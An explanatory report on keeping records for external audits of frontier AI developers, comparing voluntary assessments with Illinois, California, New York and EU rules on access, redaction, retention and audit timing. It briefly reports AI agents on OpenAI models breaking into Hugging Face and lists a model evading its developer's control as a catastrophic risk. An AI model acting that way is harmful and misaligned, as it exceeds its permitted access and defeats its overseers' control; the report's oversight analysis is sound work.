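# Record-keeping and accountability for external audits of AI developers

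## What an external audit is and why its records matter

An external audit of an AI developer, a company that trains AI models, is an independent check of its claims and practices. The auditor is the outside person or organisation that carries out the check, with access to non-public information, and signs the report. Outsiders have checked company accounts, food and aircraft for decades, but the practice is new for AI developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the field as of December 2025 and concluded that auditing in the paper's full sense did not yet exist, but that a growing practice of outside assessment could develop into it.

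External audits are needed because outsiders cannot check most safety claims from public information, and developers have fair reasons for keeping some relevant information private. A full description of the safeguards that stop a model from helping with a weapon would also help someone trying to defeat them. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives this reason, along with commercial sensitivity, for showing outsiders material that the company will not publish. An auditor examines the confidential material and publishes a conclusion, so the public has to take the auditor's word instead of the developer's. Whether that is an improvement depends largely on the audit's records, because readers who cannot see the evidence can still ask how the auditor obtained it.

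### Audit, evaluation and verification

An audit is a systematic examination of a company's activities, records, technology and claims, done to give other people grounds for believing that the company's statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. It can draw on both verification and evaluation. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" to mean confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a stated figure for the computing power used to train a model. They use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems and of the organisations that run them, though in everyday use the word means only a test of what a model can or will do.

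A developer's safety framework is a document that sets out how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks. It might contain a release rule that requires staff to test each new model for its ability to help with a cyberattack, and to withhold any model above a certain score until extra safeguards are working. Testers give the model hacking exercises, such as breaking into a deliberately weakened computer, and count how many it completes, so the result is a fact about the model. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* reports that, before releasing GPT-5, the company arranged for outside teams to test the model's offensive cybersecurity skills, among other risks.

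To verify that the company followed its release rule, an auditor needs the date and score of the hacking test, the version that staff tested and the version that customers received, the name of whoever approved the release, and proof that the safeguards were running on release day. This information is in test records, meeting minutes and people's memories. The auditor is establishing a fact about the company, so they read documents and interview staff, and hardly need to examine the model.

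These results can differ. A company may skip its own test and release a harmless model, or follow its rule exactly and release a dangerous one because it set the threshold too high. The test may also measure the wrong thing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are large AI developers, gives the example of "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model hunts for hidden text in a vulnerable system. A reviewer should ask whether these exercises measure real attacking ability or only skill at puzzles. Hacking tests can be part of an audit, but even good ones are not enough by themselves.

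To be verifiable, a claim must also be specific enough that it could be false. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, raises this problem for the annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028, which check developers against their own published frameworks. Several developers have written commitments like "we may also solicit external expert input", which an auditor could never find them breaking because it doesn't require them to do anything.

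Some outside work helps the developer without checking it. The Frontier Model Forum counts work as third-party assessment even when outsiders are supplying expertise or staff that the developer's own safety team lacks. Goodfire, a laboratory that studies the internal workings of models, is one of four "embedded" assessors (outsiders who work inside the company) that OpenAI announced in November 2026. OpenAI says Goodfire's assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Such work may well make the models safer, but it gives people outside the company little to rely on.

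### What each party needs to find out

The developer needs to know which of its secrets the auditor has seen. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI worried that embedded evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals, and that one measure under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators at work. A dated list of what the auditor opened would address part of this worry less intrusively. The developer also needs findings detailed enough to let it correct factual errors and repair faults. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish it.

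Records protect the auditor. Years later, an auditor may have to show a hostile reader that the conclusion followed from the evidence, and that a gap in the evidence came from the developer's refusal to share information rather than the auditor's carelessness.

A regulator, meaning the public authority that enforces an audit law, has to establish that the audit took place, that the auditors were independent and that the developer did not obstruct them. The published audit report will seldom be enough to establish this, so the regulator needs a way to obtain the underlying material.

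The public includes business customers, investors and insurers as well as ordinary users. They normally see only the published report, so they must be able to work out from it what the auditor examined, who paid for the audit, and how much the developer removed from the report. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and a summary or redacted version to everyone else.

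### Visits and the records they leave

A visit is any session in which an auditor has access to a developer's premises, staff, documents or systems, in person or remotely. For example, a video call with an engineer counts as a visit, as does reading internal test results over a remote connection.

The definition has to be this wide because physical presence is a poor guide to what an auditor could see. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes an arrangement that began in October 2026 with METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced models. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. A sign-in sheet at reception would show when the six came to the office, but not which systems they opened or what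 work they did from elsewhere.

Visits leave traces in three kinds of record, which differ in content and in who keeps them.

| Record | What it contains | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Audit log | A dated list of visits, requests, refusals, tests and decisions | The auditor; the developer has its own door and login records of the same events |
| Working papers | The auditor's notes, evidence and reasoning | The auditor, in confidence |
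| Report | The conclusions, with their scope, basis and limits | The auditor signs it; the developer receives it in full; the public usually gets a redacted version |

If an auditor asks for the minutes of a release meeting and the developer declines, the auditor logs the request and the refusal with their dates. The auditor then records in the working papers their assessment of how much the missing minutes matter. If the minutes matter to the conclusion, the report has to mention that they are missing.

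Custody of audit records is simple in financial auditing, where the audit firm keeps its own working papers. It is more complicated when auditors work inside the company they are examining. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce, sets out the terms of a six-week assessment on OpenAI's premises, for which OpenAI supplies the devices and infrastructure. An assessor's notes may therefore be stored on a machine that belongs to OpenAI. An auditor in that position should settle who controls the notes before writing any.

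### What the records must settle

Records help outsiders check whether an audit happened as stated. If a company writes only that outside experts tested a model before release, readers can't tell whether the testing took a month or an afternoon. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a case where the details are public. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and then received four days. The public knows this because SecureBio filled in a disclosure under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of an evaluation. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

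The records must also show what the auditor saw and did not see. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's offices. Reuters reports that the investigation was planned for two days. It took six, over three visits, and the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts of the agents' activity only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. If they had stopped after two days, they would have based their findings on less complete transcripts. Readers can tell what evidence the auditor had at each stage only if a log gives the date of each request and delivery.

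Auditors also may not read all the material they have. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the same investigators had so many transcripts that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated well below that of human researchers. Working papers therefore need to record which material a person read and which a program summarised.

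An audit's conclusion can also be hard for anyone else to check, even when the auditor has unusually good access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. METR disclosed this and published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have read that evidence differently, but the public cannot examine it.

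In such cases the check has to be done by someone who can see more than the published report. Under the Transluce agreement, the complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public will get no results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. According to terms quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo Research, another of the four assessors, cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal. The working papers may then be the only record of the interview, which is a good reason to keep them well.

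### Voluntary assessment in 2026

Nearly all of this still depends on agreement between the parties. When Brundage and colleagues reviewed the field at the end of 2025, participation was voluntary and only a few developers took part. Assessors worked under individually negotiated, confidential contracts whose terms regulators and the public could rarely see. Most had no more access than an ordinary customer, and they assessed systems at one point in time, though the companies kept changing them. Some developers did not name their outside evaluators, so sceptical readers could not question them. The best work went further, and Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four proposed AI Assurance Levels, which rate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

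METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came closer to auditing whole companies. Each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each developer, then published a public report after the participants approved which non-public information it could disclose.

In late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a promise to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The accord is one page long, and Reuters notes that it does not set out how to conduct the reviews. Each developer still negotiates with each assessor separately.

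Developers have most of the power in those negotiations, including over timing. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release. The Frontier Model Forum describes this discretion more favorably, saying that developers bring in assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results.

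The scope of an audit is also negotiable. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, whose terms vary. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether they get any access beyond the initial list. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to. The magazine, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that an investigation on such terms is not truly independent. Mowshowitz is glad that the assessments are happening, since OpenAI was not forced to arrange them, but finds them well short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Transluce likewise describes its own access as not comparable to an employee's.

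The sharpest disputes have been over publication. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as October 5, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Ten days later, Anthropic announced terms under which it cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may criticise them publicly. Reuters reported that evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, including SecureBio, still need its approval to publish.

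Some of the influence AI companies have over auditors doesn't appear in any contract. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its work, but it has disclosed, in a statement quoted by NPR, that access to unreleased models and free computing power give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave. According to Reuters, they also acknowledged that they had weighed the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had shaped their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power, and that changing this would take laws that require outside evaluations and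 specify how extensive they must be.

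## Working out which legal duties apply

As of December 2026, no law in the United States yet requires AI developers to undergo an external audit. The first such duty begins in Illinois on January 1, 2028. California regulates AI auditors but doesn't require developers to hire them. New York dropped an audit duty from its law, and a state senator has since proposed a new one. In the European Union, developers that sign a voluntary code commit to bringing in outside evaluators, and officials can also examine a model themselves.

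One audit can fall under several of these rules. If a developer in San Francisco has customers in Chicago and Paris, both the developer and its auditor have to consider California, Illinois and European law.

### Which developers the laws cover

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois all apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. When Illinois adopted its law in July 2026, only a handful of models exceeded that threshold, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, though analysts projected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The EU's threshold is a tenth of the states' threshold, so its rules cover more models.

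Under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), computing used for later fine-tuning and other material changes counts toward the threshold, along with the first training run. The audit duty applies only to a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing is therefore exempt, however capable its models are, unless its affiliates bring in enough revenue.

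A developer that newly meets the definition of a large developer has 90 days before its audit duty begins. For example, if its revenue first passes $500 million during 2028, it counts as large from the start of 2029, and its audit duty begins around the start of April.

The location of the company's offices matters little. The law firm DLA Piper points out in *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) that Illinois sets no minimum level of activity in the state. From January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The agency will publish the names of the companies that file, giving outsiders an official list of the developers likely to owe an audit a year later.

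### What an Illinois auditor must check

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The Act takes effect at the start of 2027, but the duties to have a safety framework and undergo audits begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From then on, a large developer must retain an independent auditor every year, though the Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit. An auditor who began in January 2028 would have almost no period of compliance to examine, because the framework duty would have just begun. The first informative reports will therefore probably come in late 2028 or in 2029.

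The auditor checks compliance with the Act's whole section on frontier AI frameworks, which covers more than the framework. The developer must publish a framework on ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of using its models inside the company. It must follow the framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. It must publish a transparency report with each new model and send the state summaries of its assessments of the risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it specifies. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework.

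Many of these duties produce dated documents, so an auditor can check compliance partly by comparing dates. If staff began applying a looser threshold in March and the developer did not publish the change until June, it missed the 30-day deadline.

The audit does not cover the duty to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours or the protections for whistleblowers, which are elsewhere in the Act. An Illinois auditor has to check whether the company followed its own procedure for responding to incidents, but not whether it reported them to the state on time. The Act concerns only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction,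 cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control.

The Act doesn't say how strict a framework must be. It requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, so the vague commitments that the NYU Stern Center criticised can satisfy this requirement. This is partly remedied by the auditor's duty to recommend improvements to the developer's compliance processes when there are deviations to report, but the auditor can't order a stricter framework.

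### Who may audit in Illinois, and what they may see

Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results. The auditor must be competent and have experience employing or contracting people who know about frontier model safety. It must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices".

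Other ties between auditor and developer only have to be disclosed. The Act does not bar a recent employee of the developer who has no remaining stake in it from leading the audit, as long as the report discloses the conflict. The ban on financial interests also does not clearly cover reliance on free computing power and continued access to unreleased models, a kind of dependence that METR has acknowledged.

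The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. The provision mentions only materials and gives the auditor no express right to interview employees, test a model or log in to internal systems. An auditor who needs to ask an engineer why a release went ahead will have to get the developer's agreement or argue that the Act implies a right to interview.

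The developer may also control how the auditor handles the material. The Illinois General Assembly expressly allowed "restrictions on note taking, copying, retaining, or removing materials", along with confidentiality terms and a requirement to read documents on the premises. These measures must protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. But the Act doesn't name anyone to decide whether a restriction goes further than necessary, and an auditor who can't take notes may later be unable to show what they read. The two sides should therefore agree on how to handle working papers before the audit starts.

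The auditor's report must contain:

- a description of whether the developer has substantially complied with the section
- any material deviations, with an explanation of each and recommendations for improvement
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the developer has put senior people in charge and given them enough authority
- a list of the people who took part in the audit
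- the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts among those people
- the method of the audit and the nature of the information reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

The Act does not define "internal controls", as DLA Piper notes, so the first auditors will have to decide what a detailed assessment of them involves. It also does not expressly require auditors to list documents they requested but did not receive. Careful auditors will report refusals under "the nature of the information reviewed", but others could describe only what they received.

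### Who receives the Illinois report

Under the enacted text of SB 315, the state receives a redacted copy of the audit report, although some summaries give the impression that it receives the full one. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the emergency management agency. These officials may also request access to the report, but the same redactions apply. DLA Piper reads the Act the same way and finds no explicit right for any state body to see an unredacted copy.

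The confusion may come from another clause, which exempts unredacted audit reports, and auditors' working papers and notes, from public records requests when state officials have them. The legislature evidently foresaw that officials might obtain such documents, perhaps in a lawsuit or because a developer volunteered them, but it did not create a routine way for officials to get them.

The developer decides what to redact and may remove what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those same concerns permit, and keep the redacted information for five years. The next audit provides some check on these decisions, because the redaction rules are in the section that the auditor examines and the auditor is entitled to unredacted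 versions of published documents. An auditor in 2029 could therefore judge whether the developer had good grounds for redacting parts of the 2028 report.

The developer must keep the unredacted audit report for longer, "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". The wording doesn't tie this period to the models that the audit covered. Read literally, it requires a company that always has some frontier model in use to keep every report until five years after it withdraws its last model.

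The Act does not require the auditor to keep the report or the working papers. Only the company whose conduct the report describes therefore has a legal duty to keep a complete copy. Professional standards or a contract may also require the auditor to keep records, but someone has to make sure that such a requirement is in place.

### Penalties and whistleblowers in Illinois

Only the Attorney General can sue under the Act. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer risks a penalty if it fails to have an audit performed, publish or transmit a required document, report an incident, or follow its own framework, or if it makes a false statement of the kind described above.

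That list does not include withholding documents from the auditor or destroying an old report. If a developer hired an auditor and showed them almost nothing, the Attorney General would have to argue that the result was not the independent audit the Act requires. The penalties also apply only to developers, so an auditor who signed a false report would face no fine under the Act.

Employees may notice problems that an auditor misses. The Act forbids developers to silence or punish employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents and who report a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. But the protection covers only reports to the agency, the Attorney General, federal authorities, and certain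 people within the company. The external auditor is not on that list, so an engineer who tells the auditor about a skipped test can't assume that this section protects them, though other Illinois law may. They would be safer reporting to the Attorney General as well.

### California's rules for auditors

On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes as tiers of one system. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state, and SB 813 lets them seek an additional state credential.

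The enacted text of *AB 1405*, reproduced by CalMatters (2026), applies to audits of the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct such an audit without registering with the Government Operations Agency. The law sets no minimum size for the audited company, so it can apply to audits of a small firm's product as well as a frontier model. Auditors must tell the agency which standards they use and what supports any claims that their methods are accurate or reliable. The agency will publish this information with a statement that registration is not an endorsement.

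AB 1405 gives the auditor no right of access, but the audit report must describe any matters within the scope that the auditor did not assess and "any material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access available". If a developer refuses to hand over the minutes of a release meeting and the gap is material, the auditor has to report it. Illinois has no equivalent rule. The AB 1405 report must also give the audit's scope, objectives and results, the documentation needed to show the basis for those results, suitable remedies for any deficiency, and a description of whether the company followed its internal safety standards.

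Under California's AB 1405, the audit report goes to the audited company, and no one is required to publish it or send it to the state. An auditor could therefore be franker about the report's limits than in Illinois, but the report could also have far fewer readers.

For at least ten years, the auditor must keep everything they gave the company and any documentation needed to show the basis for the results. This is the clearest retention rule for auditors in any of the American laws, and it means that someone other than the developer holds the records.

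California also has stricter independence rules than Illinois. Auditors may not audit their own earlier work, and business or employment ties, as well as financial ones, can disqualify them. A person who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit while employed by the company must wait 12 months before auditing it. An earlier version of the law also barred auditors from taking a job with the company within 12 months after an audit, but the final text bars them only from seeking or accepting one while they are taking part in the audit, so they can join the company as soon as their work on it ends.

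Licensed accountants can meet the rules on independence and report contents by following their own professional standards, as long as the report covers the subjects AB 1405 requires. Following those standards does not exempt them from the ten-year retention rule.

AB 1405 sets no fines. After a complaint, the agency may investigate and obtain the information it reasonably needs, which could include working papers. It can remove an auditor from the registry after giving notice and a chance to correct the problem, and can refer the case to the Attorney General. For accountants in good standing, the state's accountancy board investigates instead. An auditor may not stop its employees from reporting violations to the authorities or retaliate against them for doing so. The agency keeps misconduct reports for as long as the auditor remains registered, plus ten years.

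### The voluntary credential under SB 813

SB 813 creates a class of "independent verification organisations", auditors that the Government Operations Agency has designated as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), companies do not have to hire one, or undergo any audit, to develop or operate AI in California.

A designated organisation reports each year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding. The law does not require these reports to include findings about any developer. An auditor with poor records could lose its designation, because when the agency sets rules for suspending or ending designations, it must consider several kinds of failure, including misrepresentation in audit reports and "failure to maintain adequate documentation".

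A developer benefits mostly indirectly from hiring a designated auditor. The first version of the bill would have given a developer a defence against liability if a state-approved body had certified its model, and a later version would have created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under the enacted law, however, an audit performed to an identified standard is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer that hopes to rely on an audit in court has good reason to keep proof of what the auditor did, since the other side will probably question it.

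Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which speeds up both. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that the agency must publish its criteria for verification organisations by May 1, 2027. State agencies had until November 16, 2026, to recommend whether California should require on-site auditors at frontier laboratories and outside verification of developers' safety filings. The order imposes neither requirement, and both would need a change in the law.

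### Auditing under Illinois and Californian law at once

AB 1405 gave the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2029, to open the registry, a year after the Illinois audits start. The executive order sets an earlier deadline, which Asianet Newsable gives as December 1, 2027. Mondaq gives the same date in its list of deadlines but May 1, 2027, in its account of the registry. December seems more likely, because May 1 is also the deadline for the SB 813 criteria and the two are easy to mix up.

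If the agency meets the December date, auditors will be able to register a month before the Illinois duty begins, but registration will remain optional until the ban on unregistered audits starts in January 2029. During 2028, a developer can hire an auditor whom no state has registered, and Illinois has no registry of its own.

It is unclear whether an auditor conducting an Illinois audit in California will need to register after that. AB 1405 covers audits of compliance with "state law", which most naturally means California law. But a developer may use the same document in both states. Mondaq reports that OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to align with the laws of California, New York and Illinois. AB 1405 also exempts audits required by another statute that becomes operative before AB 1405's own "effective dates", and more than one date could qualify. Auditors with offices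 in California would be prudent to register.

Illinois and California law conflict more plainly over records. Illinois lets the developer stop an auditor from copying or keeping documents, while California requires a registered auditor to keep the documentation behind their results for ten years. Neither law addresses auditors who are subject to both. Such an auditor should not accept restrictions under the Illinois law that would prevent them from meeting the California requirement.

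### New York and the laws that require only disclosure

California's main frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and does not require audits. Large developers must publish a safety framework. For each new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement. DLA Piper reports penalties of up to $1 million, with no higher maximum for repeat violations. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers.

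New York's counterpart is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and amended on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules. The original act required large developers to hire a third party for an annual compliance audit. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendments removed this duty. The whistleblower clause had been removed earlier, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

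The two states require identical content in their transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. These reports are the only public record of outside assessment that American law requires before 2028. The summary of the "extent" of evaluators' involvement could be quite detailed, but it need not include their names, how long they worked or what the developer refused to show them.

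A bill before the New York State Senate, *S. 10373* (2026), would restore the audit duty in a stronger form. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it in May. An outside verifier would check each year whether a large developer had followed its framework. The verifier would also report where the framework needs more clarity and detail for anyone to judge compliance, which addresses vague commitments more directly than Illinois does. Finally, the verifier would examine whether the developer's redactions were lawful and whether its statements to the public and to officials were inconsistent with the verifier's findings.

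The bill also differs from Illinois law on who can see the full report. State officials could inspect an unredacted copy on request but could refuse public records requests for it. The verifier would write and publish the summary, so the public would not depend on the developer's account of its own audit. Regulations would set how much access developers must provide, and from 2029 only state-accredited verifiers could conduct the audits.

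*Require Outside AI Audits*, a page that tracks the bill, lists it in the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee, with a companion bill, A11636, in the Assembly. New York's two-year legislative session runs through 2026, so a sponsor would have to reintroduce the bill if it has not passed by then.

The table compares the two bills that became law in California with the Illinois Act and the New York proposal.

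| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | New York S10373 (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers of frontier models with over $500 million in revenue | AI auditors | Auditors that obtain state designation | Large frontier developers and their verifiers |
| Start | January 1, 2028 | Registration compulsory from January 1, 2029 | Designation criteria due May 1, 2027 | 30 days after becoming law; state-accredited verifiers only from 2029 |
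| Subject of the audit | Compliance with the section on frameworks | Controls needed to comply with state law | No audit required | Compliance with the framework, its clarity, redactions, and statements about risk |
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary, subject to security restrictions | No right of access | No right of access | Unredacted published documents, state filings and other necessary materials |
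| Report contents | Compliance, deviations, controls, personnel, conflicts, method, signature | Scope, results and their basis, remedies, limitations, signature | Yearly report on the auditor's methods, governance and funding | Findings on the subjects above; regulations would set further minimum contents |
| Who receives the report | Developer in full; state officials with redactions | Company under audit | Agency and legislature | Developer; state officials may inspect it unredacted |
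| Publication | Developer's summary and redacted report within 30 days | None required | No audit findings | Verifier's summary within 60 days |
| Retention | Developer: while a frontier model is deployed, plus 5 years | Auditor: at least 10 years | Auditor: 5 years for information redacted from its yearly report | Developer: at least 5 years |
| Maximum sanction | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General | Loss of designation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
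| Dated list of visits | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |

### Virginia and the federal proposals

Virginia's new law, SB 384, directs officials to study whether a system of independent verification organisations would be feasible and what effect it would have, according to DLA Piper. The state has not adopted an audit regime.

Two proposals would introduce rules for external audits of AI developers, but neither is law. Two members of Congress, one from each party, have released a discussion draft of the first, the "Great American AI Act". DLA Piper reports that it would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that large developers hire to audit them. The second, the FRONTIER Act, would require AI companies to submit their technology to third-party safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent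 audits of AI models*.

A federal law could replace the Illinois audit in practice. Illinois officials may designate a federal regime that developers can follow instead of the state's, but only if its rules for reporting incidents and for independent audits are substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer that chose this route and then broke the federal rules would also violate the Illinois Act.

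### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places special duties on the providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model carries this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Since August 2025, these providers have had to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Act doesn't require an outside body to check each year that a company follows its safety framework. In this respect, it is weaker than the Illinois law and than the EU's own Digital Services Act, which requires yearly audits of very large online platforms.

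The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published by the European Commission in July 2025, partly fills the gap. Companies may sign it to demonstrate that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent evaluators test models with systemic risk, unless a model is similarly safe to one already assessed or an early search finds no suitable evaluator. They send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report includes any available reports by the external evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, or a justification for not using any. Signatories must also keep their documentation for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

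These commitments concern evaluating the model rather than the company's conduct. A European evaluation therefore cannot simply replace an Illinois audit, but the auditor may use its results.

The AI Office has investigative powers that Illinois officials lack. It can demand documents and information from a provider, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to source code if necessary. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to fine these providers since August 2, 2026, up to a maximum of 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine a provider for refusing access for an evaluation or for supplying incorrect information in response to a request. A developer that obstructs the AI Office therefore takes a clearer legal risk than one that obstructs a private auditor in Illinois.

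### The missing list of visits

The Illinois Act, the two Californian laws and the New York bill don't require a dated list of the auditor's visits. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require audits at all. The EU's Code covers evaluators' qualifications, access and reports, but doesn't require a list of visits either.

Illinois comes closest, requiring a list of personnel and a description of the method and the information reviewed. But a report could meet those requirements by naming four auditors and stating that they read internal test results and meeting minutes, without stating how long they spent. In California, the auditor must disclose material gaps in access, but not when they asked for the missing evidence or how long the developer took to answer. If a developer delivered a crucial file on the last day of the audit, the report might not record any gap.

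Existing provisions may still require auditors to keep some of this information. Illinois auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards, which in financial auditing include rules on documenting the work. In California, a log of requests and deliveries could count as documentation needed to show the basis of the results, and the auditor would then have to keep it for ten years. However, both arguments depend on interpreting a general phrase, and a developer could dispute the interpretation.

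Regulators in some states could settle the matter without new legislation. California's Government Operations Agency may adopt regulations under AB 1405 and can make good documentation a condition of keeping the SB 813 credential. If S10373 passed, New York's regulations on the minimum contents of a report could require reports to include the dates of visits. SB 315 gives Illinois officials no comparable power over what audit reports contain.

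The parties to the first Illinois audits will probably have to write the duty to keep a log into their contracts. If a developer objects that the Act allows it to restrict note-taking, the auditor has good grounds for insisting on a log. That power exists to protect secrets and security, and a list of dates, names and times reveals very little about either.

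## Setting the dates: fixed, triggered and unannounced audits

From 2028 Illinois will require large developers to retain an auditor every year, but the law doesn't set dates for the work, so the auditor and the developer have to agree on them. An auditor can visit on fixed dates, respond to a trigger such as a release or an incident, arrive with little or no notice, or stay permanently. Auditors will find different problems under each option, and most audits will need more than one option.

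| Timing | Catches | Misses | Cost to the developer | Cost to the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed calendar | Slow problems, such as weak governance or missing records | Anything staff can put right before the date, and changes made soon after it | Low, since staff can plan for it | Low, since the work is easy to staff |
| Trigger | Shortcuts in a particular release, causes of an incident | Gradual change, and events the developer does not report | A release may have to wait | Urgent work on dates the developer largely controls |
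| Short notice or none | Everyday practice, and problems that staff could hide if warned | Brief problems, and questions that need long study | Interrupted work, and someone always on hand to admit the auditor | People on call, and wasted trips when key staff are away |
| Permanent presence | Decisions as staff make them | Whatever a small team has no time to read or has come to see as normal | Desks, equipment and a greater risk of leaks | Full-time experts, who may lose their distance |

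### Calendars and triggers

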